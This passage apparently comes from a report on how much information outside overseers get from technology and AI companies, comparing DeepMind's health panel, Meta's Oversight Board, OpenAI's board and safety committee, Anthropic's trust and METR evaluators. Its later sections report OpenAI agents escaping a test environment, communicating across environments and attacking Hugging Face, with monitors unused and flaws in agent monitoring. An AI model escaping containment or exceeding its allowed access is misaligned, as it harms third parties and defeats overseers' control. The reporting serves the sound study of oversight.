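On this evidence, OpenAI did not follow the council's advice at the time it was given. The March delay and the suspension would probably both have happened without the council, though the press coverage makes this less certain for the suspension. Dated records of the internal decision could change this assessment, particularly if they show that executives cited the January objection as a reason to stop.

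### The two missing members

The council's membership has apparently changed since its launch. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight founding members, including Sara Johansen of Stanford University and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members, without Johansen and Przybylski. The page still carried its original date of 14 October 2025 and contained no explanation of the change.

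Engadget described the council as a group of eight in March 2026, but it may have taken that number from the original announcement, so this does not show when the list changed. OpenAI has not confirmed that either researcher left, and a shorter list on a website does not prove that they resigned. If they did leave, they may have taken on other work or had a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that either left in protest over adult mode.

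## What did DeepMind's health reviewers and Meta's Oversight Board get to see?

OpenAI's well-being council has no published right to see documents or demand answers, but two other outside bodies had much stronger written terms. From 2016 to 2018, a panel of reviewers could read DeepMind Health's contracts, question its staff and hire its own auditors. Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, can ask the company questions and publish how many the company refuses to answer. Both bodies used these rights to learn things that a journalist was unlikely to find, though the facts that most embarrassed the two companies came out through the press.

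### The terms of the DeepMind panel

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up its health unit in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients whose blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and contained no AI at the time, so the health reviewers' work is better evidence about how outsiders get access to a company than about how they judge an AI model.

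Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, personally chose nine reviewers. They included a venture capitalist, Eileen Burbidge, and a former member of parliament, Julian Huppert, whom the others elected as chair. Suleyman wrote that the company needed people who would "yell at us".

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms in its first annual report. Members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They had their own secretariat and set their own agenda, and their only fixed duty was to publish a report every year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any outside expert without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company agreed to raise the budget.

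Of the six parts of information rights, the panel was strongest on documents, verification and publication. Its members saw full contracts that the public could read only in redacted form. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) described them as "empowered to ask any questions, explore any areas". Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that they had special access to the company's staff and technical systems. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should set up something similar.

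The panel's reports do not mention any duty for DeepMind to tell the reviewers about major decisions in advance. The reviewers' rights were published, but they had no obvious way to enforce them, and they acknowledged that their access depended on the company trusting them to behave responsibly.

The panel's independence was less secure than its access. Suleyman had appointed the members for one year, which they soon decided was too short to understand the technology. They proposed staggered three-year terms, with no more than a third of members leaving in any year. They had also served unpaid to show their independence, but the workload made this hard for anyone whose employer would not donate the time. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, but worried that people would wonder why a charity was saving DeepMind money. In the end they preferred a fee from the company.

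The second annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out the terms the reviewers had agreed with DeepMind. Each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year and attend at least three of the four annual meetings. Appointments would still be for one year at first, with a suggested maximum of three years in total. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside their annual report.

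Five days is a short delay that gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes. The company's control over appointments was a more serious weakness, although the published reports contain a fair amount of criticism.

### What the reviewers found

The panel's most sensitive subject was a data transfer that happened before the panel existed and was already a public controversy when the reviewers began work. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. *New Scientist* criticised the arrangement in April 2016, other media followed, and the hospital and DeepMind signed a new agreement that November.

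Their rights let them investigate it more closely. They commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, who received unredacted documents and could ask for more. He concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The same week the panel published his findings, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The commissioner agreed that DeepMind had acted as a processor.

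The campaign group medConfidential complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers "seem happy with that". This is a little harsh, because the panel did criticise the lack of clarity in the original agreement. But medConfidential had identified a real limit, which was that the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital and did not discuss the matter with it. So once the lawyer had placed the legal duty on the Royal Free, the reviewers declined to comment further. The same limit appeared a year later, when a law firm audited the hospital's use of Streams. The reviewers knew about the audit but did not see the results until their second report had gone to press.

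The security review was a clearer success. The reviewers had no expertise in testing software, so they invited three specialist companies to bid and chose First Base Technologies. Its analysts worked for two weeks and went inside DeepMind's data centre. They found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity, and the reviewers published their reports. DeepMind paid for the work but took no part in choosing the firm. An outsider without the reviewers' rights could not have commissioned this work, and the company's own assurance that its systems were safe would have been much weaker evidence.

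Some of the panel's advice changed the product. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, recommended that Streams warn staff when a phone lost its signal, and DeepMind added the warning. The panel's experts also thought the yes-or-no question "Will you see this person" could be ambiguous, so DeepMind replaced it with three options. These changes usefully improved a safety product, but they involved little sacrifice for DeepMind and served its own aims, much as the advice on ChatGPT's parental controls did for OpenAI.

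DeepMind's health reviewers wrote that, despite their access, they had struggled to understand a complex and fast-changing technology. At the briefing for their first report, Quartz's reporter thought they seemed unsure how DeepMind applied AI to health data, even after a year of asking. Any part-time board is likely to have this problem, and a larger budget for experts would help more than additional documents.

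In 2018 the panel examined DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google. The reviewers saw no plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, and every contract they read restricted how DeepMind could use it. But the company had not settled some questions about how the unit would make money, so the reviewers could not tell the public what it intended, and a right to see more documents would not have helped.

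The reviewers also noticed that a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage, although DeepMind had assured patients on its website that their data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". They asked the company to explain what the promise meant, but did not accuse it of breaking its word, since many organisations use cloud storage for sensitive data. They recommended that DeepMind specify which data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet, and look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner.

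### How the panel ended

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the team behind Streams would join Google. The owner's decision also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a governance structure for "a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort.

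The reviewers do not seem to have expected this in June. Their second report introduced 12 principles against which they planned to assess DeepMind Health every year, and it named three members who had just joined. DeepMind may not have decided on the transfer by then, in which case it had nothing to disclose. But a panel with a right to advance notice could at least have published its opinion of the move while Google could still reconsider.

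In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Their doubts about access are hard to reconcile with the first annual report, in which the panel described its access as almost unfettered, and with Suleyman and King's (2017) claim in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that it had "full access".

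The two accounts may describe different things. The reviewers could have inspected a kidney app and its contracts in detail and still learned little about Google's plans for the unit that made it. A signed report is usually better evidence than a complaint relayed by two news outlets. But the reviewers wrote their reports while they still had to work with DeepMind, which may have made them more polite.

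Huppert later reviewed the experiment in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* and found the case for stronger legislation "very strong". He argued that even if an organisation's present leaders are benevolent, nobody can be sure this will continue. He also thought that laws are blunt instruments and limited in what they can achieve.

### The Oversight Board's powers and money

Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power than the DeepMind panel had, but over a narrower subject. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can ask the board to review the company's decision to remove or keep a post on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. Five members consider each case, and Meta must carry out their ruling on the post. Everything else is advice, including the recommendations the board adds to its rulings and the longer policy opinions it writes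 at Meta's request. Meta (2023) says that these opinions are not binding but that it responds publicly to their recommendations within 60 days.

The Oversight Board's binding power reaches very few posts. Users submitted about 524,000 appeals between October 2020 and June 2021, according to the board's first transparency reports. The board decided 11 cases in that period and overturned Facebook's decision in eight. Its shortlists had a larger effect, apparently because the prospect of a public ruling often led Facebook to check its own work. When the board asked the company to confirm that shortlisted cases were eligible, the company found that 38 of its original decisions had been wrong and took action on 35 of the posts.

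Meta pays for the board through a trust, a separate legal entity whose trustees manage money for a stated purpose. It committed $130 million to the trust in 2019, which covers the members' pay and a full-time professional staff. Because the money is in a trust, Meta cannot take it back after a ruling it dislikes. The trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for how they decide cases. DeepMind's reviewers, by comparison, had to ask the company they were criticising for another £9,315.

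Funding the Oversight Board through a trust still leaves Meta with some influence, because Meta chose the trustees and must decide whether to add money when the balance runs low. The trust therefore gives less protection as the balance falls. Secure funding lets members complain about missing information without risking their pay, but only if they notice that it is missing.

The Oversight Board's charter lets it request the information it reasonably needs for its deliberations. In practice, Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) often decided what was reasonable. In the cases it had published by June 2021, the board had sent Facebook 156 questions. Facebook answered 130, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. It refused several questions about a user's earlier behaviour because it considered them irrelevant to the case. It also declined to say whether politicians or their staff had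 contacted it about the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts.

Meta has a reason to answer the board's questions, because the board can publish any refusals. The response rate of 83% seems respectable, though it doesn't measure whether the answers left out important facts. It also covers only the board's first months of decisions, so it doesn't show how Meta has behaved since.

A slow answer can have the same effect as a refusal. In late 2020, the company's lawyers took several weeks longer than agreed to confirm that one shortlisted case was eligible. They found no legal obstacle, but by then the case could no longer be selected.

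### The cross-check dispute

Cross-check gives posts by prominent users an extra review before the company removes them. Meta has presented it as a way to avoid mistakes. In January 2021, Facebook asked the board to rule on its suspension of Trump's accounts, and also asked how it should treat political leaders in general. Facebook did not mention cross-check in that request, although the board came to believe that the system covered many such leaders. It brought up cross-check only when the board asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through the ordinary moderation process.

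In its ruling that May, the board recommended that Facebook explain how it selected accounts for cross-check and publish the system's error rate alongside the rate for ordinary moderation. Facebook said it was "implementing fully" the first recommendation, but its new explanation did not say how it chose the accounts. It rejected the second, saying its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

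In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The documents showed that Facebook's cross-check system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to a 2019 internal review, the company had never examined up to 90% of the reports made against posts in the system.

The board publicly demanded an explanation on 21 September, and Facebook briefed it the next day. The company said it completed an average of just under 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, which is up to 3.6 million a year. It argued that this was a small number compared with the millions of moderation decisions it made daily, but admitted that its wording could have misled people. It also disputed the Journal's 90% figure, which it said came from informal analysis of individual cases, and claimed that moderators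 now reviewed 84% of the posts flagged in the system.

Facebook's own figure supports the board's complaint. By that figure, moderators reviewed 84% of the flagged posts, while the other 16% stayed online without review despite an initial finding that they broke the rules. Facebook had told the board that cross-check meant an additional review, but had not explained that some posts never received one.

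In October the Oversight Board's four co-chairs publicly concluded that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" and called its failure to mention cross-check in the Trump referral "not acceptable". This was a strong use of the board's right to publish, and its funding made criticizing the company fairly safe. Facebook agreed to hand over the documents the Journal had reported on and to provide more context in future cases. It had also asked the board for a policy opinion on cross-check.

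The board published that opinion on 6 December 2022, more than a year later. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* described it as the most detailed look at the system so far. Because the opinion was advisory, Meta could choose which recommendations to accept. In an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta said its changes would make cross-check "more effective, accountable and equitable".

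Some critics thought the board was poorly placed to give this advice. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) acknowledged that the opinion was direct about Meta's attention to its corporate interests, but argued that the board's structure repeated some of the design choices it criticised. The argument has some merit, because the board heard only a handful of the hundreds of thousands of people who appealed, and Facebook told the board that it added users to cross-check when the board selected their appeals.

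### Rights, reporters and leaks

The table traces the main discoveries in both cases to whatever first brought them out.

| Information | What first brought it out | What the body's rights added |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with DeepMind's use of 1.6 million patients' records | Press criticism | Unredacted contracts and a legal opinion |
| Weaknesses in the security of Streams | The panel's own audit | Published test reports |
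| DeepMind Health's move to Google | The company's announcement | No known contribution |
| The role of cross-check in the Trump case | A question from the board | A public account in the ruling |
| The size of cross-check and its unreviewed posts | Leaked documents | A briefing, newer figures and internal documents |

The right to ask worked well when members already knew roughly what they were looking for. DeepMind's reviewers knew that any medical app might have security flaws, so they could send somebody to look for them. The Oversight Board had no similar reason to suspect that cross-check covered millions of people. It has acknowledged that it never directly asked Facebook how large the system was, and it had little reason to, because the company had spoken of a "small number of decisions." The board could not apply Milgrom's rule of treating silence as bad news, because it did not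 know that anything was missing until the Journal published its story.

The board added to what the leak had achieved. Facebook disputed the leaked figures, and newspaper readers could not make it provide better ones. The board obtained a briefing within a day, a figure for current reviews and an admission that the company's wording was misleading, all of which put Facebook on record. The company might have given a similar briefing to an advisory council without formal rights to limit the scandal, but such a council would have found it harder to publish a list of what it had not been told.

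Facebook's promise to volunteer wider context was probably the board's most valuable gain from the dispute, because members no longer have to guess that a hidden system exists before they can learn about it. The promise is hard to enforce, since the company still decides which context is relevant, but the board said it would report publicly on whether Facebook kept it.

An AI company's advisers would need such a duty even more. The Oversight Board mostly judges posts that its members can read, and Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake. Advisers considering a new model cannot see its dangerous behaviour by looking at the product, and the company may be unable to reverse the harm after a release.

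## Do directors and trustees of AI companies learn more than advisers?

Directors have a legal right to company information, whereas the Oversight Board had to rely on Facebook's promise to volunteer it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets directors inspect almost any company record that they need for their work. OpenAI's directors had this right in 2022, as well as the power to dismiss the chief executive, yet one of them says the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

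### What a director can demand

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, directors may examine company records if their purpose is "reasonably related" to their role on the board. Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, writes that a director with such a purpose has "virtually unfettered" access, at least equal to that of the other directors. Managers therefore cannot show a safety report to some directors and withhold it from another. The law firm Morris James links this right to the duties that directors owe to stockholders, since directors need the company's records to protect the company.

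Stockholders have a narrower right. They must show a purpose related to their interest as stockholders, according to Reed Smith's *Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2021). Investigating suspected wrongdoing qualifies, but they must offer more than a bare allegation.

An adviser is not a director and usually not a stockholder, so she can demand only the information a contract promises her. Buying a share would not help much, because to inspect company records she would still need a purpose connected with her investment, and a worry that teenagers may grow too attached to a chatbot might not be enough. A company could, however, give its advisers a director's inspection right by contract.

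Even a director's right to information has limits. In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered which communications count as corporate records. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to request what they need rather than "all communications", which could include routine business exchanges. This limit could matter at an AI company, where an engineer may mention a worrying test result in a chat message weeks before anybody writes a report. In another case that year, the court restricted a director who wanted to use the records to compete with the company or harm it. Morris James called that decision "almost unprecedented", and opposing a launch on safety grounds is very different from helping a competitor.

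Section 220(d) is strong on two of the six parts of information rights, the scope of documents and the right to ask. It does little for notice, because a director who has never heard of a launch doesn't know to ask about it.

### OpenAI's directors in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and one of the four directors behind the decision, gave her reasons on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

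Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, answered the first complaint in *The Economist*. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This fairly describes how the launch looked beforehand, and few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the launch that seemed too minor to report became the company's main product, which shows why directors should not rely on managers to decide which launches are important enough to mention.

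Toner's second complaint is about claims that directors could check if they thought to. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. An adviser without a right to documents would have had to accept Altman's assurance. But the directors had no reliable way to learn about things nobody told them. According to the same report, they learned by chance, from an employee in a hallway, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

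Much of the evidence against Altman came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a long memo for the independent directors that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Few advisory boards include a member who also works at the company alongside its executives.

The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority but little real authority. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned after five days. Toner and two of the other three directors left the board. The four had published almost none of the evidence that persuaded them, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not assess.

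OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

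Taylor responded to Toner's account by saying that the review had found no link between the dismissal and concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This weakens any claim that the directors dismissed Altman over a dangerous product. But Toner's complaint was that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, which is compatible with a breakdown in trust. The summary does not settle whether the board had advance notice of ChatGPT or received false information about safety processes, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

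### What the Safety and Security Committee may see

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change, on conditions that gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee much clearer powers than any advisory board has.

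Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

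The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He must be a director of the Foundation and must not be a director of the company, so section 220(d) does not by itself give him the access that the company's directors have. The memorandum gives him most of that access. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive everything that the company's directors regularly receive and anything else they are given about safety and security. Delaware's terms appear to be similar, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes them as granting him "all director information regarding safety and security".

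Another clause, which may be even more useful, requires the company to give the Foundation free access to the employees, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle use this clause to have somebody rerun a safety test. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in a disagreement many of the same people would be on both sides.

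The main weakness is that Kolter's access depends on what the company's directors receive, so if managers don't tell the directors about an incident, he isn't entitled to hear about it either. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting incidents to the committee and gives the committee no right to publish what it learns.

The right to attend the company's meetings also belongs to the chair alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026 as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, his appointment met a requirement of the memorandum about six weeks before the deadline and left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Unless OpenAI has made some other arrangement, Christiano depends on his colleagues to tell him what happens at the company's meetings. In *Personal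 statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Has the committee used its power?

When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter partly answered this in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback.

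His testimony is the best evidence in these cases that authority can help a committee get information. If a launch has to wait until the committee is satisfied, managers who want to launch have a good reason to answer its questions quickly. The uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model uses her power to approve in the same way. Facebook, by contrast, could decline to answer the Oversight Board's questions and keep its policies unchanged.

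But Kolter was describing his own committee, and he did not identify the models or explain what the extra data revealed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups, quotes his testimony in a review of the restructuring. The campaign found the testimony encouraging but wanted to know when and why the committee had used its powers.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anybody to help the committee, whose members all work part-time. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not reflect his view of the committee. Part-time directors who can request every test record but have no staff to help read them will probably rely on managers' summaries, as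 an advisory board would.

### What did the committee know about the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain's review, a team noticed in May that agents in separate environments were communicating, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

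No public document shows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. So the committee had a role once the attack was public, when information is easiest to get.

Managers probably did not tell the committee about the warnings in June, since staff had decided that the activity did not justify stopping the evaluation and would have had little reason to report it to directors. In that case, the committee's members had the authority to intervene but no reason to use it. If managers did tell them, they had both the information and the authority, and either misjudged the risk or failed to stop the tests. But this is a guess, because the organisation's internal reports are mostly secret.

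OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and it has acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on the evaluations involved. The company could not have briefed the committee on the attack before noticing it. Information rights give a committee access only to what the company knows, so they can't make up for missing monitoring. A committee with the power to require safeguards could have insisted on the monitoring beforehand, but only if it had known that the monitoring was missing.

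The timing of the committee's reviews may also have mattered. Its responsibilities cover the development of models as well as their release, but all the interventions Kolter described concerned delays to models. A release gives managers a reason to approach the committee, while an internal test can begin without anyone asking for its approval.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company. The introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight" but does not mention the committee. Bonta sued under state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition rather than for breach of the 2025 memorandum. A court could therefore decide the case without establishing what Kolter or his colleagues knew, although the evidence might still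 reveal it.

The lawsuit contains more about Bonta's own access. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to meet his office regularly and give it "timely information about its operations". He opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it instead supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

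OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. If they are accurate, even a state attorney general struggled to get incident records from the company, though he, unlike an adviser, can ask a judge to intervene.

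Directors can also learn about problems from employees, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other bodies responsible for safety oversight. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three have an interest in criticising their dismissal, but their warning is plausible. If employees become more cautious, the committee will hear less from them, whatever its legal powers.

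### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside overseers are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023. They have power over who sits on the board but no direct power over the release of a model. The design provides for five trustees who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first group, which included Christiano, and the trustees elect their successors.

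The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could choose one of the five directors, and its share was to rise in stages to a majority. Its early choices included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither made his career in AI safety, so they probably need specialists to interpret the evidence.

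Under the 2023 description, the trustees would get notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This would presumably cover a merger, but less clearly a new model. In October 2024, Anthropic added a more specific commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. When it decided that a model did not need stronger safeguards, it would share the decision and the underlying report with its directors and the trust before proceeding. The trustees would then have the information while it could still affect the outcome. But the directors could change the policy after consulting the trust.

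Under Delaware law, the trust should also be able to request records as a stockholder if it has a proper purpose, and the directors it elects have broader access under section 220(d). But those directors owe duties to Anthropic, which may limit what they can tell the trustees. The trustees could therefore choose most of the board and still know less about a particular model than the directors they chose.

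Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, criticised the arrangement on the forum LessWrong in 2024 because a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the required majority or the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could overrule the trustees.

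Anthropic explained in 2023 why it included this power. It considered the trust an experiment, wanted a way to correct serious mistakes in its design, and had set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. Ordinary amendments would need the trustees' agreement. These are sensible reasons to include an override, but they don't explain why the required majority had to be secret. The secrecy matters for information as well as independence, because managers have less reason to be open with trustees whom investors can easily overrule.

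### Does authority replace information?

A veto alone is not enough. In the earlier release example, advisers who could block the model but never saw the test result would have to treat every model alike, so they could do no better than an uninformed adviser who always recommends release.

Directors and trustees therefore need information to use their legal authority, but that authority can also help them get information. It helps most when managers need consent and must answer questions to get it, as they apparently did when Kolter's committee reviewed new models. It helps much less when managers can act without asking, as with ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and the tests in the summer of 2026. A director who doesn't know about such actions is in nearly the same position as an adviser, and requiring managers to report launches and incidents would help her more than giving her another power to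 stop them.

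## What can outside evaluators see inside AI companies?

In 2026, outside researchers with no legal authority over AI companies tested unreleased models, read training records and interviewed staff. Many of them worked for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of advanced AI. An advisory board would not need everything these researchers received, and its part-time members could not analyse much of it. But the researchers' contracts are useful precedents, because a company that has let some outsiders read its monitoring records will find it harder to tell others that this is impossible.

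### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its answers and reasoning, including versions without safety training | Assertions about the results | At least 20 business days |
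| AL2 | Also train it on new data and see how probable it considered each word | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They interpret the European Union's code of practice as requiring at least AL1, and think companies could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried AL3, which gives full access to a model's internals, on a closed model. They relied on public information, so some companies may have shared more in private.

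An advisory board has little use for a model's internal calculations, but it could ask for the same information about the company's tests. In the earlier release example, the adviser only needs to know whether the test raised an alarm, so a truthful AL1 assertion would be enough. She would need the AL3 reports to check that the assertion was true or to judge whether the test was any good.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used written assertions from the company. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. A board could send a similar checklist before every launch, even if none of its members could run a test.

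Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information helps evaluators less if they have no time to use it. A board of busy professors and clinicians would probably need at least twenty business days' notice, or four weeks.

### What METR saw before the September pledges

OpenAI used to give outside testers little freedom to publish. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required testers to get written approval before publishing research from their work. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester who thought her access was inadequate could not easily explain why.

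METR got more access in a project that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

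According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence it could use in public. An advisory board could work the same way, with a frank report for management and a shorter one for everybody else. The weakness is that each company decides what non-public evidence about itself the public sees.

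METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more rushed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to study how its agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

The three evaluators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' summaries were often wrong or missed key details. An advisory board with unlimited access to documents would soon have the same problem.

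Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises.

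METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers had no independent right to reveal that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Advisers who recommend a safety measure likewise can't check whether the company adopted it if their access ends when they deliver the advice.

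### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators verify that the company was following its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Later that month, Apollo Research argued that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore needed to be inside the company before a release was near. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may also have known too little during that earlier period.

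Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. OpenAI later said that its embedded assessments supported this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an independent assessment can be very narrow, so OpenAI could meet the White House commitment without keeping Altman's promise.

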